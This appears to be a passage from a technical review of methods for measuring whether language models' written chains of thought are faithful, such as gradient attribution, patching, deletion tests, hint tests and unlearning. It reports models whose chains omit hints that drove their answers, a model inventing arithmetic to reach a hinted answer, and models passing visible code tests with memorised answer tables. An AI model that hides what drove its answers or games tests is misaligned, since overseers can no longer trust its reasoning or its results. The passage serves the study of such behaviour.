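Every edit or patch takes at least one extra run of the model, so testing a long chain step by step is slow. Gradients are faster. The software runs the model once, then works backwards through its layers to calculate how much the answer's probability would change if the vector at each earlier token changed very slightly. This gives a score for every token of the question and the chain. But replacing one word with another is a large change, so gradients and interventions can give different results about which text matters.

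### From gradient to score

Let F be the log-probability of the answer, and let eₜ be the embedding of token t, the vector that represents it before the first layer. The gradient Gₜ = ∂F/∂eₜ lists how fast F changes with each number in eₜ. Researchers commonly reduce this list to one score in one of these ways:

- Gradient norm = ‖Gₜ‖, the length of the gradient vector. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token supports the answer or counts against it.
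- Gradient times input = Gₜ · eₜ. This estimates how far F would fall if a researcher replaced the embedding with zeros.
- Integrated gradients = (eₜ − bₜ) · Ḡₜ. Here bₜ is a baseline embedding that stands for missing text, and Ḡₜ is the average gradient as the whole input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text.

Two tokens can have the same gradient norm but different values of gradient times input. For example, if both have the gradient (0.3, 0.4) and their embeddings are (2, −1) and (−4, 3), the gradient norm is 0.5 for both, but gradient times input is 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second.

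An advantage of integrated gradients is that the token scores add up to the difference in F between the real text and the baseline. But the researcher has to choose the baseline, and Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that the scores depend heavily on this choice and on the path from the baseline to the text.

### Confident answers have small gradients

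Training usually minimises the loss −F. The gradient of this loss with respect to the answer's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. The size is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.40 when p is 0.60.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and that swapping Ana's chain for one that ends in 28 lowers the logit of 29 by 6 in both cases:

| | Probability of 29 is 0.99 | Probability of 29 is 0.60 |
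|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Probability after the swap | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Change in log-probability predicted from the gradient | −0.06 | −2.40 |
| Actual change in log-probability | −1.61 | −5.09 |

Both answers flip, even though the gradient is 40 times smaller in the first case, which would suggest that the chain hardly matters there. Integrated gradients do better here because they average the slope over the whole change, which gives 1.61/6, or 0.27, in the first case instead of 0.01.

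Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, apply a similar idea to every operation in the network. They run the model on a fixed response twice, once with the real question and once with chosen question tokens masked. They replace each derivative with the ratio of the change in an operation's output to the change in its input. The token scores add up exactly to the measured drop in the response's log-probability. However, how that total is divided among tokens depends on a convention, because the method splits the joint effect equally when two quantities change together, such as an attention weight and the value it multiplies.

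The model's confidence matters less when researchers compare earlier tokens within one text. For an answer of a single token, the factor 1 − p multiplies every earlier token's gradient, so it cancels out of a ranking or a percentage share. It doesn't cancel for longer answers. If the model writes 29 as two digits, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, this factor gives the second digit 40 times as much weight as the first.

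### Longer chains get larger shares

Adding up the gradient norms in the chain and in the question can give the chain a larger share just because it has more tokens. Suppose the chain has 100 tokens, the question has 20, and every token has the same gradient norm. The chain's share is then 100/120, or 83%. If the model repeats itself for another 100 tokens with the same norms, the share rises to 91%.

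Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but can understate the influence of a long chain. If the model takes its answer from a single number in the chain, every irrelevant word around that number lowers the average. Researchers could instead compare the chain's share with that of an equally long text that contains nothing useful, such as filler or a chain for another question.

Length also complicates the results of an early study that applied gradients to chains. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models. They took 50 questions from each of four datasets and marked the words a person would consider relevant, such as the numbers in a math problem. They measured how strongly these words influenced the final answer with and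 without a chain.

With a chain of thought in the prompt, the relevant words' influence scores fell on all four datasets and with every gradient method, though Wu and colleagues had expected them to rise. The researchers suggest that the gradient was spread over more tokens, since the prompts with chains also contained longer worked examples. The scores would also fall if the model took its answer from the chain, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

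The scores also varied less when the researchers reworded the question or sampled a new response, which they interpret as greater robustness. But smaller scores usually vary less in absolute terms, so it would be fairer to compare variation relative to the average score. Chains generally didn't make these small models more accurate, except on film reviews, where accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that need their chains.

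### The gradient stops at the written word

To calculate a gradient, researchers give the finished text back to the model and treat every token as fixed. When the model wrote Ana's chain, it chose 36 from a list of possible tokens. That choice jumps from one token to another, so it has no derivative that researchers could trace back.

If the 12 in Ana's question had been 13, the model would have written 39 instead of 36 and reached a different answer. But the gradient calculation holds the written 36 fixed. The model can use that 36 without referring back to the 12, so the 12 may get a score near zero.

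However, only the chain's words are fixed. The question also affects the internal states at the chain's tokens, and the gradient counts that influence towards the question's score even though it passes through the chain. The same thing happened in the thyroid experiment when Bürger and colleagues fixed only the chain's words.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, recover the missing influence by scoring every generated token or sentence, not just the answer. Their method, CAGE, works like this:

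1. For each generated sentence, use any attribution method to score all the sentences before it, including earlier parts of the chain.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that each sentence's incoming scores add up to one.
3. Treat the scores as links in a graph. Multiply the scores along each path from the question to the answer, and add up all the paths.

These invented scores show how it works for Ana's problem:

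| Sentence being explained | "3 boxes of 12 pens" | "gives away 7" | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step: 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Second step: 36 − 7 = 29 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – |
| Answer: 29 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Looking only at direct links, the sentence about boxes has a score of 0.05 for the answer. But it also contributes 0.90 to the first step, and 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.55 to the second. Its total influence on the answer is

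0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.58

The sentence about giving pens away gets the remaining 0.42. If A is the table of direct scores, the table of total scores is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a few terms because influence only moves forward through the text.

Every path leads back to the question, so the question's total is always one, whether or not the model used its chain. CAGE can show which parts of the question matter, but this total doesn't show how much the answer depends on the chain. To measure that, a researcher has to look at the direct links. In the example, 0.90 of the answer's incoming score comes from the chain.

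The method also sets a step's link to zero if the step makes the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz did this because negative scores can flip sign repeatedly along a path, and unnormalised scores can grow without limit. They describe the graph as a simplified picture of influence, not an account of the model's internal computation.

Later methods use the same idea. Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that tracing scores back through the chain even once improves them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies path sums to models that process both images and text. It scores each token as (1 + incoming influence) × outgoing influence, so a chain token ranks highly if earlier text strongly influences it and it strongly influences the answer.

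### Gradient shares and KL scores

Jia and colleagues developed scores for necessity and completeness from both gradients and attention blocking. Let gₜ be the norm of the loss gradient at token t. Their gradient scores are

Grad-Nec = sum of gₜ over the chain / sum of gₜ over all tokens

Grad-DE = sum of gₜ over the question / sum of gₜ over all tokens

"DE" stands for direct effect. A faithful chain should have a high Grad-Nec and a low Grad-DE. "All tokens" includes the answer's own tokens, so the two scores add up to less than one.

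For the other pair, they block the answer's attention to one part of the text and measure how far the distribution of answers moves:

KL-Nec = KL(normal distribution ‖ distribution with the chain blocked)

KL-DE = KL(normal distribution ‖ distribution with the question blocked)

KL-DE can be low even when the chain's written words are incomplete, because the chain's internal states still contain information from the question after the question is blocked. If blocking the question left the model with only the chain's words, KL-DE would on average equal I(P; A | C), the definition of incompleteness.

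Confidence distorts the KL scores too. If blocking the question lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, and there is only one alternative, the KL divergence is 0.07 nats. A drop from 0.60 to 0.51 is just as large in percentage points but gives only 0.016 nats. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE rose and fell with the uncertainty of the answer, while Grad-DE changed much more smoothly. They therefore prefer the gradient scores for models that are nearly certain of their answers.

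The paper also recommends the KL scores for models whose weights aren't available. But blocking attention requires control over the model's internals. Without that control, a researcher can only run an open model on the same text, which shows how much the open model depends on the chain.

### A test on two models

To validate the scores, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA questions and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. By their judgments, 89.4% of chains from Qwen3-8B acknowledged it, compared with 54.3% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

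The gradient scores ranked the two models as expected. Qwen3-8B had a higher Grad-Nec and a lower Grad-DE, and an outside model was also less uncertain about the answer when given Qwen3-8B's chains. KL-Nec ranked the models in the opposite order, because blocking the chain had a smaller effect in Qwen3-8B. All these differences were statistically significant.

However, two models are too few to validate a score, because a score unrelated to faithfulness would still put them in the right order half the time. The significance tests show that the models differ across many questions, but not why. The two gradient scores also aren't independent evidence. They share a denominator, so when the chain's share rises, the question's share will usually fall.

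Chain length alone could produce the same order. Suppose the question has 200 tokens and every token has the same gradient. Ignoring the answer's own tokens, a chain of 1,000 tokens then has a share of 83%, and one of 500 tokens has 71%. With five models, an unrelated score would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching the complete order. A better test would compare chains of similar length from the same model that do and don't acknowledge the hint.

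The reversed KL-Nec result may not be an error either. In every case tested, the hint was strong enough to change the answer. If the model can follow the hint directly from the question as well as through the chain, blocking the chain changes little, even when the chain openly mentions the hint. Acknowledging a hint and depending on the chain are different properties, so correct measures of them can disagree.

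### What happens to the scores after training?

Jia and colleagues also changed training to make answers rely more on the chain. In one method, they block the answer's attention to the question while updating the model's weights. In another, called CoT Gradient, only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the update.

They first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Compared with ordinary training, all four of their methods lowered Grad-DE and raised Grad-Nec. The researchers then checked this with an intervention. They changed the hint's number in either the question or the chain, and compared how far each change moved the answer:

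balance = (effect of the chain − effect of the question) / (effect of the chain + effect of the question)

With ordinary training, the balance became increasingly negative, meaning the question had more influence. With three of the four new methods, it stayed near or above zero, and the fourth improved less consistently. This is the paper's closest comparison of gradients and interventions on the same models, and the two broadly agree.

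A higher chain share doesn't mean that a misleading question has less influence. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with CoT Gradient on math problems without hints, which raised Grad-Nec and lowered Grad-DE. But when they later added wrong hints, this model followed them about as often as one with ordinary training. The main difference was that its chains continued to reveal the hint.

Length may explain part of the change in scores here too. In the code-repair task, some models learned to pass the visible tests with a table of memorised answers, and the new methods often made them write that table in the chain as well. Those extra tokens can raise Grad-Nec even if the answer doesn't depend on the chain any more than before.

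### Attribution patching

Gradients can also estimate what a patch would do without carrying it out. Let M be the quantity of interest, such as the answer's log-probability, a the current internal state, and δ the difference between the donor's state and the current one. The exact effect of the patch, and the estimate called attribution patching, are

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

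*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this gradient-based estimate as a linear approximation of exact patching that needs less compute. A single backward pass estimates the effect of every component in the model, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patches for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They looked at the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a second-order correction, which adds

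½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. It accounts for how the slope changes along the patch. These are some of the results for attention heads:

| Model and task | Linear estimate | With correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, picking a larger number | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, picking the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, picking the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
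| Pythia-410M, picking the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The error of the linear estimate ranged from 7% to 69% across the 14 combinations of model and task. The paper says that a single correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%. In its main table, though, the correction reduces the error by 4–62% in twelve cases and by 92% in one, and more than doubles it in the remaining case.

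That last case is the name task with Pythia-410M, where the patches are so large that the correction overshoots. The same can happen with Ana's answer. When its probability is 0.60 and the chain swap lowers its logit by 6, the true change is −5.09. The linear estimate is −2.40, and the corrected estimate is −6.72, which is closer but overshoots. When the probability is 0.99, the corrected estimate is only −0.24, while the true change is −1.61. Dividing the patch into several small steps and correcting each one avoids most of the overshoot but takes more computation.

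Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the later parts of the network, which respond nonlinearly to the patch. They identify unreliable estimates by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the linear estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

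A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), runs exact patches on a small sample and uses them to correct the other estimates. This works because the errors have a pattern. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and estimates for the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts. On individual prompts, the method reduced the error on Gemma-2-9B by 17–26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches for the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many fact-recall prompts, learned corrections reduced the error by 75–79%.

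These tests covered tasks such as choosing a name, recalling a fact or making a verb agree with its subject, usually with a small change to the prompt, and none used reasoning chains. Patching a step of a chain replaces the states at many tokens, and adding up separate estimates for those tokens leaves out their interactions. If a chain states 36 twice and either copy is enough to produce the answer, each copy may have a gradient near zero. The sum will then be near zero too, although patching both copies could change the answer. It is also unclear whether errors recur across chains in the same way, because the same calculation can appear at a different place in each one.

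### Checking attributions by deleting text

Researchers usually check attribution scores with a deletion test. They remove pieces of text in order from highest score to lowest and record the probability of the original output after each removal. If the scores are right, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better.

Suppose a text has four sentences, and the probability falls from 1.00 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 as a researcher removes them one at a time. The area under the curve is about 0.28. If the researcher removes the important sentences last, the probability might instead fall to 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.05, for an area of about 0.67.

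Walker and Ewetz used this test on questions that require several steps of reasoning, and tracing scores through the graph improved the result in all 120 comparisons. The improvement was often smaller for gradients than for methods that remove text. With Qwen3-8B on math problems, the area fell from 0.204 to 0.196 for integrated gradients and from 0.195 to 0.154 for scores based on removing one sentence at a time.

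A deletion test can favour methods that resemble it. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) score the parts of a chain by removing each one, measuring how the probability of later text changes, and fitting a linear model to the results. In the default version, without a penalty to shrink the scores, each part's score is the drop in log-probability when that part is missing. The method did better than attention blocking on a test that perturbs the text according to the scores, by up to 15–30% on GSM8K across four reasoning models. This is good evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing text, but weaker evidence about what the model uses when nothing is missing.

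The replacement for deleted text also matters. Walker and Ewetz replace deleted sentences with the end-of-text token, and their integrated gradients use that token's embedding as the baseline. Liang and colleagues mask question tokens with the same token, so their scores divide up the same kind of drop that a deletion test with that token measures. On a deletion measure with Qwen3-8B, their method had the lowest area on 10 of 13 tasks, including math problems, where its area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for Pan and colleagues' method. A test with a different replacement, such as plausible alternative sentences, would show how much of that lead depends on the masking token.

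Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a more basic bias in a softer version of the test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and checks whether the output stays the same. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more words and therefore tends to do better. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089.

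Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Random scores then came last on average in this test, and no method was clearly best. But most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. In the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on average with Llama-3.1-8B.

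Another way to check scores is to compare them with text that ought to matter, but this can rank the methods differently than the deletion test does. Walker and Ewetz measured how evenly each method covered the relevant sentences of a math problem. With only direct scores for Qwen3-4B, integrated gradients did better than sentence removal on coverage (0.38 compared with 0.19) but worse on the deletion test (an area of 0.31 compared with 0.24, where lower is better). The coverage measure assumes that the model uses every relevant sentence about equally, which may not be true.

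Pramanik and colleagues compared methods by subtracting the score each gave an irrelevant passage from the score it gave the passage containing the answer. This difference was between −0.28 and −0.41 for integrated gradients on four models, and between 4.25 and 5.10 for the paper's own method. But the paper defines the scores in a text as adding up to one, so the difference can't exceed 1. The published figures must be on some other scale, which makes it hard to tell how badly integrated gradients did.

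A more direct check is to use gradients to choose steps and then intervene on them. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each internal activation in a Qwen3 model by its gradient and selects the steps with the highest scores. It then sets the activations of those steps to zero, lets the model continue, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing steps at similar positions in the same chain. This can reveal high-scoring steps that don't matter. To find steps that matter despite a low score, such as one of two copies of a result, researchers would also have to intervene on a sample of low-scoring steps, singly and in groups.

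## Do high dependence scores mean that the written reasoning is faithful?

Researchers often report a high dependence score as a high faithfulness score. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful chains, replaces each chain with an ellipsis and counts how many of 500 answers change. The more answers change, the more faithful it considers the chains. But a model can rely on text that gives a false account of its answer, and it can write an accurate account that it doesn't need. That makes four cases:

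| | The chain reflects what drove the answer | The chain misrepresents what drove the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the chain | The model can't do Ana's sum in one go. It writes 36, subtracts 7 from it and answers 29. | A hint favours option B. The model writes a one-sided argument for B that never mentions the hint, and would not choose B without the argument. |
| The model doesn't use the chain | The model multiplies and subtracts internally, then writes out the same two steps. It would answer 29 without them. | The model says yes to every question about prime numbers, and writes a calculation that it ignores. |

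The prime-number example comes from Barez and colleagues. Deleting or altering the chain can distinguish the top row from the bottom row, because the answer changes only if the model uses the chain. To distinguish the columns, researchers need to know what drove the answer without relying on the chain's explanation, so they usually introduce the cause themselves.

### Checking the scores against a planted fact

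Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested which scores can be used to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They planted the false fact that the singer Rihanna is a researcher in one version of a model, and that she is a lawyer in another. Both versions answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

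They gave both explanations to the same version and scored each one. A metric gets 1 point if the faithful explanation scores higher, half a point for a tie and nothing if it scores lower. The metric's diagnosticity is the average of these points, which would average 0.5 for random scores. Other tasks involved counting objects after reclassifying some of them (a countertop becomes a fruit) and answering StrategyQA questions after altering one of the facts they depend on.

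Four of the metrics alter the explanation. Truncation keeps only the first third, the filler-token metric replaces all of it with dots, a third metric inserts a mistake, and the fourth paraphrases it. The score is how much the answer's probability falls. For paraphrasing, the score is reversed, because rewording a faithful explanation should not make the answer less likely.

The fifth metric, CC-SHAP, leaves the explanation unchanged and uses Shapley values to estimate how much each token of the question contributes to the answer and to the chain. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, which ranges from −1 to +1. Suppose a version of Ana's problem includes a hint, and the contributions of the 3, the 12, the 7 and the hint are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for the answer, but 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0 for the chain. The similarity is 0.19, which is low because the hint contributed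 most to the answer but nothing to the chain. CC-SHAP is therefore meant to distinguish the columns of the four-case table. A high value doesn't show that the model used its chain, since the same parts of the question may influence the chain and the answer separately.

These are the diagnosticity scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Metric | Fact-checking (Qwen / Gemma) | Object counting (Qwen / Gemma) | StrategyQA (Qwen / Gemma) |
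|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Truncation | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |

The filler-tokens metric performed best overall. On StrategyQA, the task most like ordinary multi-step reasoning, no other metric in the table did significantly better than chance. Results from the paper's fourth task, on analogies, are unreliable because the models often did not adopt the planted facts, which contradicted things they had learned well, such as capital cities.

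The results depend heavily on how researchers score the metrics. In an early version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper, which counted ties as failures, the filler-tokens metric scored 0.824 for Qwen on fact-checking but only 0.280 for Gemma, and the paper concluded that every metric often fails to beat chance. Giving ties half points can't account for the whole rise in Gemma's score to 0.893, because even if all the remaining pairs had been ties, the score would have reached only 0.64. According to the published paper, the choice of whether to ignore the sign of a change in the answer's probability also has a large effect.

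Even the good result for filler tokens says less about faithfulness than it seems to. The model, the question and the dots are the same for both explanations (apart from the number of dots), so that part of the score nearly cancels when the two are compared:

[p(no | faithful) − p(no | dots)] − [p(no | unfaithful) − p(no | dots)] = p(no | faithful) − p(no | unfaithful)

The remaining question is whether the model is more confident when given the explanation that matches its planted fact. In the main experiments, the prompt states this fact, so the unfaithful explanation contradicts the prompt. The test shows that models detect this contradiction, but not that a large drop under filler tokens identifies faithful chains in general.

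The same cancellation explains why filler tokens scored exactly 0.500 on fact-checking when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed. If both explanations lead to "no" and the dots lead to the same answer each time, every pair is a tie. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous scores are generally more diagnostic than these yes-or-no scores. They are probably right, since continuous scores also did better for most of the other text metrics, but for filler tokens the test's design made ties almost inevitable under yes-or-no scoring.

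Most of the explanations were also synthetic, because the researchers needed texts that definitely stated the planted fact, and the explanations Qwen wrote itself often didn't reflect it. Diagnosticity was generally lower with the model's own explanations, but the difference was not significant. A model's real chains of reasoning are longer and less direct than one sentence about Rihanna's job, so these scores are probably closer to a best case.

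### Does the chain mention the hint?

The most common test for misrepresentation plants a hint instead of a fact:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours an option it didn't choose.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They arranged the options so that the correct one was always in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They also give 36% as the share of answers that changed, which is a different quantity. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time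 and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Those percentages became the best-known evidence that chains are unfaithful, but they depend on which classifier checks the chains. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the chains from 10,276 cases in which one of twelve open reasoning models had switched to a hinted answer. The first searched for 38 text patterns and found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of the chains. The second added a panel of three language models to check the chains that matched no pattern, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and gave 69.7%.

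The two methods disagreed most on hints that appeal to someone's opinion. The patterns and panel together counted 97.3% of chains with these hints as acknowledging the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Of these 2,034 chains, the first method alone found an acknowledgement in 883, and the second alone in two. For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, the two rates were 80.6% and 77.7%. The methods also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

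Suppose a chain of thought says "The professor suggests B, but I should work this out myself" and then argues for B. A search for the word "professor" counts this as acknowledging the hint, but a judge checking whether the chain gives the hint as a reason for its answer may not. Both readings are defensible, but neither shows how much the model relied on the hint, because the text only shows how the chain presents it. The evidence for reliance is that the answer switched to B when the hint was added, and a single switch can also be chance if the model was already likely to give either answer.

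### Making the model forget a step

The unlearning test in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* changes the model's weights instead of the text. For example, to make a model forget a step saying that a spa trip is restful, the researchers train it to give that statement a lower probability while trying to keep its other behaviour the same. They then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful, and they count the whole chain as faithful if it has at least one such step.

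Two controls check the forgetting itself. Efficacy is the relative fall in the step's probability, averaged over its length:

efficacy = (p before − p after) / p before

If the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.1, efficacy is 0.8. Specificity is the share of other questions on which the model's answer stays the same. Zaman and Srivastava reused the method in their later paper on hints and checked specificity on 20 questions per dataset. For the one model that needed new settings, they chose those that gave the strongest forgetting while leaving at least 95% of answers on a held-out set unchanged.

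That limit is less strict than it sounds, because a chain passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. Suppose each round of forgetting flips 5% of answers as a side effect, independently of the other rounds. A chain with five steps would then pass 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵) even if none of its content mattered, and a chain with ten steps would pass 40% of the time. The share of steps that change the answer is a safer score than a single pass or fail.

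Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such a share in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They also point to a further side effect in mathematics and code, where numbers and operators occur everywhere. A model that learns to avoid the 36 in "3 × 12 = 36" hasn't necessarily forgotten that product, and it may now make mistakes on unrelated problems that involve 36. They therefore used only multiple-choice questions about science and logic.

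Even when the forgetting works perfectly, the test measures stored knowledge rather than use of the written text, because the model gives the scored answer without a chain. The test also includes only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, so it leaves out every question for which the chain changed the answer. A chain that passes fits best in the bottom left of the four-case table, because its content reflects something the model relied on, but the model could answer without the text. The test can make a model forget only what the chain states, so it can't reveal an influence that the chain leaves out, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

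### Chains that hide a hint and still matter

Zaman and Srivastava combined these tests in their later paper. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata that names the answer, and black squares that mark the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. For every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the chains in which the hint changed the answer did not mention the hint. With metadata and black squares, almost no chain mentioned it.

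They then ran the other two tests on the chains that didn't mention the hint. In many combinations, more than 20% of these chains passed the filler-token test, meaning the model no longer gave the hinted answer when dots replaced the chain. The rate reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. At least half of that model's eligible chains passed the unlearning test on every question set and with every hint. Gemma-3-4B did better on the filler-token test and worse on the unlearning test.

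These two metrics cover nearly opposite sets of chains. A chain passes the filler-token test if the answer changes without it, but is eligible for the unlearning test only if the answer stays the same without it. A model whose chains often change the answer will tend to have many passes on the first test and few candidates for the second. Comparing the two rates is therefore little help in judging which model is more faithful, though the researchers take the conflicting results as a reason to use several metrics.

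Their mediation results are easier to interpret. Chains that never mentioned the professor raised the probability of the hinted option under the original question. They also lowered the combined probability of the other options, in some cases by more than the hint did directly. The balance between direct effects and effects through the chain was clearer for the other two hints. Most of the metadata hint's effect was direct, while most of the black squares' effect passed through the chain.

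The black squares are therefore the clearest evidence that high dependence does not imply faithfulness. Almost no chain mentions them, yet most of their influence runs through the chain, and one model's dependence on such chains was the highest in the filler-token test. If leaving out the hint counts as misrepresenting the reasons, all of these cases belong in the top right of the four-case table. A researcher who measured only dependence would place them in the top row and might call them faithful.

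Zaman and Srivastava use the indirect effect to argue that such chains are more than rationalisations written after the decision. That conclusion needs a further comparison, because the indirect effect can be positive even when the decision came first. Suppose the model settles on B as soon as it sees the hint, writes an argument for B, and ends with "so the answer is B". Placing this text beneath the original question will raise the probability of B, if only because the model copies the last line. Repeating the test without the sentences that state the answer would show how much of the effect comes from the argument.

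They also used the logit lens to look for traces of the hint inside the models. Tokens related to the hint appeared around the word "answer", after expressions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. Their appearance at the start of steps suggests that the hint shapes the argument from early on, which would fit the gradual drift that Macar and colleagues found when they moved hinted chains to unhinted questions. As with probes, though, the model may not use the information that researchers can read from its states.

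### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many components, and a few sentences can't describe all of it. In their view, a chain can describe part of the reasoning accurately and still omit an influence. They add that a chain may mention a hint in a final check even when the hint had no effect, so a mention proves little about faithfulness. They would keep the hint test as a measure of what models write, but not of faithfulness.

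(Their "incomplete" isn't the opposite of completeness as Jia and colleagues define it. A chain that carries the whole effect of a hint is complete in that sense, even if it never mentions the hint.)

To test their view, they had the models answer each hinted question 128 times. If a model omits a hint only because it is being selective, some of its chains should mention the hint. If the omission is more systematic, extra attempts shouldn't help. Their score, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

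faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

n is the number of chains that ended in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, increasing k made little difference.

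The rise to 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because the score grows with k whenever a model mentions the hint at least occasionally. A model that did so in 13% of its chains would score 0.9 at k = 16. False positives from the judge also raise the score as k grows. The judge was a language model that agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time. If it wrongly found a mention in 5% of chains, a model that never mentioned the hint would score 0.56 at k = 16. The flat results for the other two hints suggest that such errors were rare there, but they also weaken the argument, because by the researchers' own criterion, omissions that persist over repeated attempts look like real unfaithfulness.

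The experiment also does not confirm the suggestion in the paper's abstract that tight limits on length cause much of the problem. The researchers increased the number of chains, not their length, because a model with more room may stop early anyway. Someone overseeing a deployed model normally sees one chain per answer, so the rate for a single chain matters more in practice than the best of sixteen.

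Barez and colleagues take the opposing view. They call a chain faithful only if it is sound, meaning that the reasoning follows proper standards; the answer depends on it; and it is complete, meaning that it discloses every relevant cause of the conclusion. A dependence score tests at most the second condition, so on this definition it cannot establish faithfulness by itself.

Their first condition is open to question. If a model miscalculates 3 × 12 as 38 and writes 38, its chain is unsound, but it accurately reports the mistake, which an overseer would want to see. The two sides disagree less about the third condition than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a partial account can be informative, and they don't expect a chain to match the internal computation one to one. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that the absence of hint words doesn't prove that a chain is unfaithful,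 not that all chains are faithful.

Both should reject one example from Barez and colleagues, in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer is 4 and the model invented arithmetic that turned 0.8 into 4. Whatever else that chain omits, it contains a false step. A chain is harder to judge when every sentence is true and the facts all favour the hinted option. The way the hint test selects cases is a reason not to call the omission harmless there, since the test keeps only questions on which the hint changed the answer. The chain therefore leaves out the only difference between this prompt and the one that produced a different answer, which will mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose B rather than A.

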